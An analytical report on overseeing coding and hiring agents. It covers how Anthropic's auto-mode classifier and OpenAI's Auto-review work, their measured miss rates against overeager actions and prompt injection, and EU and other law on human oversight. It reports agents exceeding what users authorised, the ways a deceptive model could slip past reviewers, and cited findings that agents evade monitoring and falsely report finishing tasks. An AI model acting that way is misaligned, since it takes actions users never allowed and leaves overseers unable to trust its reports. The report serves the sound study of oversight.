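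### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is the setting in which Claude Code uses a classifier in place of most permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the system in detail. A proposed action passes through these checks in order:

1. **The user's own rules.** According to Anthropic's documentation, the software checks "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and the first match decides. An "ask" rule still brings up a prompt for the person. Auto mode ignores very broad "allow" rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
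2. **Built-in permissions.** Claude Code lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without consulting the classifier. Anthropic's reasoning is that developers can review such edits through version control, which records each change to the code. The October 2026 paper *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which uses auto mode as a baseline, describes the same exemption for file operations.
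3. **The classifier.** It checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

Unlike Replit's code freeze, the rules in the first step are enforced by software.

The classifier is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March version) and works in two stages. The first gives a single yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material, reasons through it in writing, and can overrule the first. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs on only a few.

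Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It removes the results because they may contain text planted by an attacker. A separate program scans them for prompt injection before the agent reads them. Anthropic tested other arrangements on its set of overeager actions, which are harmful steps an agent takes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. The classifier performed worse when it also received the explanations and results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

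Because of this restriction, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel a particular job number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. By August, Anthropic had begun giving the classifier some facts about the agent's environment, such as whether code is going to a public or private destination and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

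More than twenty default rules define what the classifier should block, including mass deletion, sending data outside the organisation, disabling logs and changing resources that belong to other people. The classifier is also instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them from a shared server. This partly answers Wang and colleagues, who argue that software cannot infer what users leave unsaid, because the classifier is supposed to refuse when authorisation is unclear. However, it still has to recognise that the request is unclear.

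Auto mode blocks some actions even when the user asks for them. Anthropic calls these "hard denies", and they include sending code or passwords to an outside destination. To do that, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic also lists actions that Claude Code never approves automatically in any mode, such as dangerous deletion commands, although users who bypass permissions can turn off the prompt for those.

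When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the refusal. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, return the session to manual approval. If the agent has no way to ask anyone, the software ends the run. The person who takes over may have been away from the work for hours, which is the takeover problem that Bainbridge described.

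### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer alternative to skipping all permission checks, but still recommended running it in isolated environments. In an engineering account from the same period, Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off the prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action.

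On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Users who had pinned a different default kept it. Enterprise customers, and developers using Claude through its API or a cloud provider, still had to turn auto mode on, though Anthropic planned to change this within about a month. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic extended the plan from Claude Code to most Claude apps, with auto mode due to become the default for new sessions the following week. The safety data in the announcement cover only Claude Code, so they do not show how well the classifier works in the other apps.

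As an option for people who would otherwise have no checks, auto mode only had to be better than nothing. As the default, it also affects people who had been reading their approval prompts, so it has to be compared with their judgment too. Anthropic argued in August that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user. That could be true even if some users would be better off deciding for themselves.

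### A reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. The coding agent works freely inside a sandbox, usually without network access, and has to request approval for anything outside it. With Auto-review, a separate Codex agent answers the requests that would otherwise go to a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as a change of reviewer that gives the coding agent no additional permissions.

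Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

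Codex's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier. It sees tool results and the agent's messages to the user, and it can run read-only checks. The extra information could help it work out where a job number came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to text that an attacker may have planted. OpenAI reports that in synthetic tests the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving remote code execution, the theft of secrets or uploads to outside servers. The prompt-injection figure falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletion and data tampering, although the researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the cases it allowed were not serious.

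Codex interrupts the turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews. The user can then approve one denied action for a single retry. The request still goes back to the reviewer, which can deny it again if the organisation's policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

OpenAI does not present Auto-review as a guarantee. Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that it does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where no review takes place. For everyday use, OpenAI advises developers to adjust the sandbox so that common safe work needs no approval, and to use the reviewer for the rest.

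### How many dangerous actions get through

Anthropic sells the product it is evaluating, and it ran or commissioned all the tests in its August announcement. Its earlier engineering account reported results on three sets of actions:

| | False alarms on real employee traffic (10,000 tool calls) | Misses on real overeager actions (52) | Misses on synthetic attempts to leak data (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
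| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because a reviewer that wrongly blocked one action in twelve would soon annoy users as much as the approval prompts it replaced.

The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is imprecise because it represents about nine of 52 actions, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a model to recognise, the true miss rate is higher.

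In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A general request to tidy up some work, for instance, does not authorise overwriting its shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument that models are unreliable at inferring what a user intends.

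Anthropic later ran a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones, which Anthropic used to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

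The result on the unseen attacks is more informative, since Anthropic could have tuned the classifier to the shared set. It suggests that the changes helped against new attacks as well as familiar ones. But the 7% cannot replace the earlier 17%, because the 7% comes from deliberate attacks and the 17% came from agents overstepping while trying to help. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

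### Harm in real sessions

Tests of a classifier do not measure whether people who use it suffer less harm, so Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data for training. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 represented damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

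These percentages describe flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety systems flag harmless ones. Suppose that 10 out of every 10,000 sessions end in serious harm in either mode, and that the systems flag all of them. If they also flag 150 harmless manual sessions and 410 harmless auto-mode sessions, the harmful share of flagged sessions is about 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, although the two modes are equally safe. The systems could plausibly flag more harmless sessions in auto mode because those sessions run longer and contain more actions. Anthropic could address this by publishing, for each mode, either the harm rate across all sessions or the rate at which its systems flag sessions.

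Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advised careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure, so users who followed this advice would have kept manual approval for the work where mistakes do the most damage. Manual sessions could then show more serious harm even if manual approval worked well. But if people gave auto mode their longest and most complicated tasks, the comparison would understate auto mode's benefits.

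Another problem is that the grader is a model that has to judge whether the user asked for the action, and the classifier often gets this judgement wrong. If the grader makes similar mistakes, it will record some of the harm that the classifier allowed as requested by the user, and the 2.4% will leave that harm out. Human graders who did not know which mode a session had used could check for this, but the announcement reports no such check. The comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it is much weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns people to a mode.

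### A stress test on ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first independent evaluation of auto mode. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. They varied how specific each request was, how many items it might cover and how much was at stake. A fixed answer key listed which items the user had authorised the agent to change.

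The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in isolated test environments and attempted 253 actions that would change something. By the answer key, 142 of these were unsafe, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81.0%. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, which missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones it checked and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Raising the stakes made auto mode more cautious but not much more accurate. The miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while the false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

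Anthropic's examples of overreach that auto mode would block include deleting branches and cancelling jobs. In the stress test, auto mode missed 17 of the 22 unsafe actions on branches and 17 of the 32 on jobs. The test situations did not exactly match Anthropic's examples, but the results suggest that blocking a few known incidents is easier than handling their many variations.

Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%. They placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side to make the task hard, whereas Anthropic collected mistakes from ordinary work. They also tested one model with simulated tools, ran each request once, and used another Claude model to judge the actions. A person who checked 50 of those judgements agreed with 44. The results date from April, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

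The experiment did not include human reviewers, so it does not show whether people would have done better. An inattentive user might have approved most of the same actions. But the person who made the request would at least know which job was theirs, and a prompt showing the job's name would give them a chance to notice a mistake. Asking the user seems most worthwhile in these cases.

Ji and colleagues also compared complete tasks with and without auto mode. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely with all permission checks bypassed and 32.8% with auto mode, a small gain of about four tasks out of 128.

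### What Willison accepts and what he doubts

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of AI systems, accepts much of Anthropic's argument. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he agrees that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not behave safely, and that auto mode is a better solution. His first objection is that auto mode still failed to block 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers.

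How much a lower miss rate matters depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous. It reduces harm only if dangerous attempts don't grow faster than the miss rate falls, and auto mode encourages people to give agents more work. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. These customers chose auto mode, so it may not have caused the whole difference, but even a 25% increase would be small compared with a large fall in the miss rate. The tradeoff would be worse for agents that run unattended for many hours, because they take far more actions than anyone would have approved by hand.

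Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. Anthropic cites a test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, in which no injection attack succeeded against its latest models in auto mode, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack in which a malicious software package poses as an ordinary step in setting up a project, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. The classifier would treat the command as routine work, and most people probably would too. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm. That is closer to OpenAI's arrangement, in which the sandbox sets the limits and the reviewer handles requests to go beyond them.

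Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. With auto mode as the default, someone has to recognise in advance that a change is high-stakes and either switch modes or write an "ask" rule for it. According to Anthropic's documentation, "ask" rules take effect before the classifier, so a company can require a person's approval for every command that deploys code to its live systems. Any dangerous command the rule doesn't cover will still go to the classifier.

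## The case for human oversight as a legal duty

People who regard human oversight as a duty hold that anyone denied a job, a loan or a benefit by an automated system is entitled to have a person responsible for the decision who can change it. They think this duty would remain even if the system made fewer mistakes than the person. Error rates, the main subject of the dispute over automated reviewers, therefore matter less to them.

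Suppose a company's recruiters wrongly reject eight of every hundred suitable applicants, and an agent would wrongly reject five. Switching to the agent would help three people, but the other five would still be wrongly rejected, and a ranking alone gives them no way to object. They need accountability, meaning that an identifiable person or organisation has to explain the decision and face consequences for it. They also need contestability, a real chance of getting the decision changed. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, warns against confusing accountability with transparency. A company can publish exactly how its ranking works without giving rejected applicants anyone to complain to.

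This argument establishes that someone must be accountable for the decision, but that person could also review it on appeal. Approval in advance matters most when an appeal would come too late or never. A job applicant rarely learns that an agent misread their CV, and if they do find out and object, the employer may already have filled the post.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. It mainly binds the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, the company that uses the system, has separate duties. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that month's amendments.

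Under the first paragraph, providers must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This fits poorly with the view that people are owed a responsible human regardless of the error rate, because it justifies oversight by the harm it prevents. Data-protection law supports that view more firmly.

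The third paragraph requires oversight measures that fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The fourth lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Under point (a), they must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected results.
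- Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of it. Knowing about a bias is not the same as resisting it, and the clause sets no standard for how well they resist.
- Point (c) covers interpreting the output correctly. For a ranking, that would include knowing whether a score of 71 differs meaningfully from a score of 68.
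- Point (d) covers deciding not to use the system in a given case, and disregarding, overriding or reversing its output.
- Point (e) covers interrupting the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Stopping safely is harder for an agent than for a machine on a factory floor. If someone stops a hiring agent after it has sent 40 of 200 rejections, 40 people have received rejections that may be wrong, and the other 160 have heard nothing. The provider has to work out in advance what a safe halt would be. For example, it could make the agent save its drafts and record which messages it has sent.

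The fifth paragraph of Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 prescribes approval before action only for these systems. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the kind of oversight other high-risk systems need depends on the risk that remains after the provider's risk assessment. An approval gate could therefore be necessary for some agents but not others.

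### What the deployer has to do

Article 14 would achieve little if the employer gave the controls to someone without the time or authority to use them, so Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. A junior recruiter who reads carefully but is not allowed to overrule the ranking lacks the necessary authority.

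The European Commission's *Article 26* lists further duties. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think using it as instructed presents a serious enough risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers must also tell people when a system listed in the Act's Annex III is used to make or assist decisions about them.

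These duties fall on the company. The recruiter who supervises the agent does not become the deployer by clicking "approve", and the company cannot meet its duties by naming that recruiter in a policy. But Article 26 does not protect the recruiter from being blamed inside the company when something goes wrong.

### Which agents fall under these duties

The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. The first covers safety components of regulated products and some AI systems that are themselves regulated products, including certain medical devices. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, creditworthiness, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An agent's status depends on its intended use, so the same model with the same tools can be high-risk in one job and not in another.

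Many coding and office agents fall outside the high-risk category. Nannini and colleagues mapped nine common kinds of agent to the rules that apply to them. A recruitment agent that screens CVs is high-risk. An agent that writes and tests code, manages someone's email or summarises research usually is not, although other duties may apply, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. An agent that processes invoices is high-risk only if it also does something like assess creditworthiness. Article 14 would therefore not require the company in the invoice example to have a clerk approve the 4,800-euro payment. It also would not normally apply to the coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Replit, which are the focus of most public argument about permission prompts. A contract, a company's own accounting rules or a sector's regulations may still require human oversight.

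Adding a person does not take a hiring agent out of the high-risk category. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, treat human involvement as irrelevant to classification because it does not change what the system is for. The draft also treats linked agents as one system when their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, so a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting the ranking and the rejection emails between two agents. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, concludes that an employer's tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a hiring decision, even if a person makes the final choice.

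An exception covers Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision (quoted in Skadden's *AI Act Update*, 2026). An agent that books interviews for people a recruiter has already chosen might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify, since a customer can turn an office assistant into a recruiter by typing a request. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Nannini and colleagues say the original vendor still faces legal risk if it could have foreseen the use. They advise vendors either to prohibit uses in hiring, credit and healthcare by contract and block them in the software, or to design for the strictest rules that could apply.

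### The postponed dates

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Its preamble attributes the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Chaturvedi and colleagues still describe the duties as in force since 2 August 2026.

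The transitional rule may matter as much as the postponement. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring agent in November 2027 and use it without being subject to Article 14 until its design changes significantly. Vendors often replace the models inside agents, so they and the regulators may well disagree about which replacements count as significant.

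### Why instructions are not enough

Article 14 is written in general terms. The details are meant to come from prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Following the standard is voluntary, but once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

In April 2026, prEN 18229-1 was still a confidential working draft, and the European standards bodies hoped to complete the set of standards by the end of the year. The draft's public scope covers Articles 12 to 14 of the Act. Nannini and colleagues therefore use the Act itself to infer what the standard should require. They expect that providers will have to document the agent's type of reasoning, its level of autonomy, whether it keeps learning after release, how oversight interacts with that learning, and the consequences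 of taking or not taking an action.

They argue that oversight of agents has to include constraints outside the model, because training can teach a model to evade supervision, and an instruction in the prompt cannot be relied on to remove that tendency. A language model learns from text that contains many examples of people and organisations evading supervision, and it may imitate them. Further training by trial and error can also reward evasion. If an agent scores higher when a grader misses a shortcut, it may learn to hide shortcuts.

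They cite evidence from others' work, including a survey by Kim and colleagues, which they describe as documenting agents that learned to evade monitoring and misreport their own states, and tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. The second finding is useful for designing oversight even if the agents had no tendency to evade anyone, because an overseer who reads only the agent's own summary will miss a false report, whatever caused it.

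The practical conclusion would hold even if agents did not learn to evade oversight, as the deleted Replit database showed. If a recruiter has to approve rejections, the software should prevent the agent from sending them until the recruiter has done so. Nannini and colleagues say that, besides enforcing permissions, the software should ensure that the right person makes an informed judgement before a consequential action. They say Article 14 requires this to be determined case by case, and that no existing software for controlling agents does so. Their reading is demanding, and a regulator could interpret the words "appropriate and proportionate" as allowing something simpler.

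They also propose that, while an action awaits a person's approval, the software pause only the steps that depend on it, so that approval doesn't become a bottleneck. A hiring agent could keep arranging interviews while a recruiter considers the rejections. After the decision, the software would check the dependent steps again before running them, because the situation may have changed.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

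Until December 2027, an applicant in the EU who wants a person to look at a rejection has to rely mainly on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

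There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. This requirement comes closest to the duty described at the start of this section. The affected person has this right without anyone having to show that the machine is less accurate than a recruiter.

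Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company that puts a person between the ranking and the rejection can claim that the article no longer applies, which gives it a reason to add someone who merely clicks to approve. European data-protection regulators anticipated this in guidelines from 2018, which require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same logic, a ranking that recruiters almost always follow might count as the decision.

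Genuine human involvement therefore takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but a hiring agent remains high-risk under the AI Act even with that involvement. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not amend the GDPR. In a separate proposal in November 2025, the European Commission suggested rewording Article 22 so that companies could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

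### Singapore and California

Singapore has chosen guidance over a general duty. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents, which advises organisations to define when a person must approve an action. In July, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). According to Fintech News Singapore, the paper covers agents that act by themselves, for example by starting payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications.

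SAFR describes software that determines when oversight happens. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists its four parts: a check of the agent's identity and authority, a store of the rules that apply to the agent, an engine that compares each proposed action with those rules, and a log of every decision. Some actions run automatically, some run but are flagged for review, and some pause before running. Eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa, helped develop SAFR. SAFR is close to the external constraint that Nannini and colleagues want, and is more specific than anything in Article 14.

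SAFR is also much weaker in law. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. A bank would not breach a rule by ignoring it, and a customer could not use it to demand a human review.

California's law of September 2026 concerns firing decisions made only by AI. As with Article 22 of the GDPR, its scope depends on how much a person must contribute before a decision no longer counts as fully automated. Because the law covers firing, it protects employees but not rejected job applicants.

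### A hiring agent and the record it leaves

Suppose a company in the EU receives 400 applications for one post. Its agent reads the CVs, ranks the applicants, proposes 20 for interview and drafts rejections to the other 380. By 2028, with a newly released agent, the company would be subject to both the AI Act and the GDPR. A recruiter would need to be able to act at five points:

| Point | What the recruiter can do | What would record it |
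|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | Check and change the criteria for the ranking | Both versions of the criteria, with reasons for the changes |
| After the ranking | Open any application, including those near the bottom, and see what the agent relied on | Which applications the recruiter read, and their notes |
| Before rejections go out | Hold the batch and move people out of it | Each change, who made it and why |
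| While rejections are going out | Stop the agent and see which messages it has sent | The result of a practice stop, and lists of sent and unsent messages |
| After an applicant objects | Reconsider the application and reverse the result | The objection, the reviewer's answer and the outcome |

The third point matters most because nobody can unsend an email. Nannini and colleagues include emails to third parties among the irreversible actions for which a later review may not be enough. An approval gate on the email tool would enforce the pause. At the fifth point, the reviewer should ideally be someone other than the recruiter who approved the rejection, although neither Article 14 nor Article 22 specifies this.

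Suppose the recruiter approves all 380 rejections in 12 minutes. The log records a name, a time and 380 approvals, which proves that someone with the right password was present. The average of just under two seconds per applicant is also good evidence that the recruiter did not read the applications. Longer gaps between approvals would prove little more, because the recruiter could have spent that time reading carefully or away from the desk.

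Counting overrides would not establish whether oversight works, because a recruiter who changes 30 results may be correcting errors or adding their own prejudices. If managers set a target for overrides, recruiters will meet it whether or not the ranking is wrong.

Two of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would also provide better evidence of judgement: having the recruiter assess some applications before seeing the agent's ranking, and planting known errors in fictional applications. A second recruiter could also re-read a random sample of 40 of the 380 rejected applications, which would be better evidence of the quality of the oversight than all 380 approvals. If four of the 40 deserved an interview, the best estimate is that the process wrongly rejected about 38 people, though with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 90.

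The law does not clearly require any of these tests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises Article 14 in terms of what overseers should be able to do, such as interpret outputs correctly and override them when necessary. An auditor can confirm from documents that a company gave training and installed an override button. Finding out whether the recruiter can recognise a bad ranking requires testing the recruiter on rankings with known errors.

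Many companies lack even the documents to show how they oversee their agents. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. The chart shows who reports to whom, but for Article 26 the company would need to show who oversees this particular agent, what training they had, how much time they get and which decisions they can reverse without asking their manager. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that research papers are often just as vague, recommending human oversight without specifying who reviews, what evidence they use and what power they have to overrule.

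### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such mandates can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms. His first finding was that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and they often override it when it is right. The section "Whether people notice when an agent goes wrong" covers how often people catch agents' errors.

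His second point is that if oversight does not work but everyone assumes it does, the requirement gives agencies a reason to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have to reject. Officials can answer a complaint about a flawed system by saying that a person always makes the final decision. When harm occurs, people blame that person rather than the vendor who built the system or the managers who bought it. In the hiring example, the company could tell an applicant that a trained recruiter approved the rejection, then discipline the recruiter for not reading 380 applications, even though it had not given the recruiter time to read them.

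Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink, who sees the same risk in the AI Act and warns that the overseer could become a "liability sponge" for failures they had no realistic way to prevent. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would review this evidence and could refuse approval. In the hiring example, the company would test the oversight on fictional applications before rejecting any real applicants. If recruiters missed most of the errors planted in those applications, the company would have to redesign the process or give up the agent.

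Defenders of mandates have several replies. One is that Green judges overseers by how many errors they correct, but a hearing and an explanation are valuable to an applicant even if the decision stays the same. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, a technology executive at the database company MongoDB, mostly agrees with Green that each human checkpoint should demonstrably reduce a risk. But he accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even when people rarely intervene. The argument about hearings works well for appeals, where the applicant meets someone. It is much weaker for approvals in advance, because the 380 applicants gain nothing from an anonymous recruiter who spent two seconds on each of them.

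Another reply is that the AI Act requires human oversight in addition to a sound system. Providers must meet Article 14 as well as requirements on risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity, so adding a recruiter would not make an inaccurate ranking lawful. This distinguishes the Act from many of the policies Green studied, but the difference depends on enforcement. Regulators may check for a named overseer more often than they check accuracy if accuracy is harder to check.

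Defenders of mandatory human oversight can also object to the delay that a requirement for evidence would cause. Such a requirement protects people only if governments enforce it against companies that would rather not wait. Until then, an oversight mandate at least gives applicants someone to contact. In addition, Green wrote the proposal for public agencies, which answer to voters. Private employers have no comparable public to approve their hiring software, so a regulator would have to approve it instead.

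The two positions are compatible in principle, since a legislature could require both a responsible person and proof that the person can do the job. The more likely obstacle is cost. Pan cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that human oversight already makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Companies that also had to test their overseers would have a strong reason to use fewer of them, and legislators would then have to specify which decisions are important enough to require a person regardless of cost.

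## Whether people notice when an agent goes wrong

Green's objection to oversight mandates depends on the claim that people often fail to notice when an automated system is wrong. The case for an automated reviewer depends on much the same claim. Those who want people to decide consequential actions, however, expect a rested reviewer with a clear prompt to catch most serious errors.

### Approving a dangerous command

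Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026, in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment, where they answered the agent's permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

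Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%). The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline looks like approval fatigue, but even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command. A break that fully restored a tired tester's attention would only bring the catch rate back to about 17%, so the fatigue remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose could not have prevented most of these misses.

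The decline may also exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic does not say how it decided when to show the dangerous command, or how many testers saw it late. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them reaches the fiftieth sooner than someone who reads each one, so the group that saw the command late may have contained more testers who were careless from the start.

It is unclear how far the result applies to developers working on their own projects. Testers lost nothing if files were deleted from a disposable environment, so some may have understood the command and approved it anyway. Developers have more to lose and know which files matter. On the other hand, people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and dangerous commands in real work are often less obvious than these. Personal stakes would probably raise the catch rate, but it would have to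 rise more than sixfold to match the classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Low stakes alone cannot explain the decline, since they were equally low throughout, but a dull, artificial project may have made people tire faster.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment cannot show whether one person in seven is reliably careful or everyone is careful one time in seven. In the first case, an employer could find the careful people and give them the job.

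The most serious omission is the false alarm rate, or how often testers refused harmless commands. A tester who refused one prompt in seven at random would also catch about 14% of dangerous commands. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands about as often, the early catch rate of 17% reflects some ability to recognise danger, but the late rate of 5% is barely higher than the ordinary refusal rate.

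Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. A slight bias in the design would not explain such a large gap between the testers and the classifier, but choosing commands that the classifier handles well could explain part of it. Anthropic does not list the commands.

The participants in Yan's experiment who decided on every action did much better than Anthropic's testers, blocking 60% of the oversteps. But more than a third of their decisions involved an overstep, whereas Anthropic's testers had one dangerous command among possibly dozens of routine ones. Yan's participants also judged everyday actions, which are easier to understand than a shell command. Either difference could explain much of the gap, and neither experiment varied them.

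### Reviewing work that looks finished

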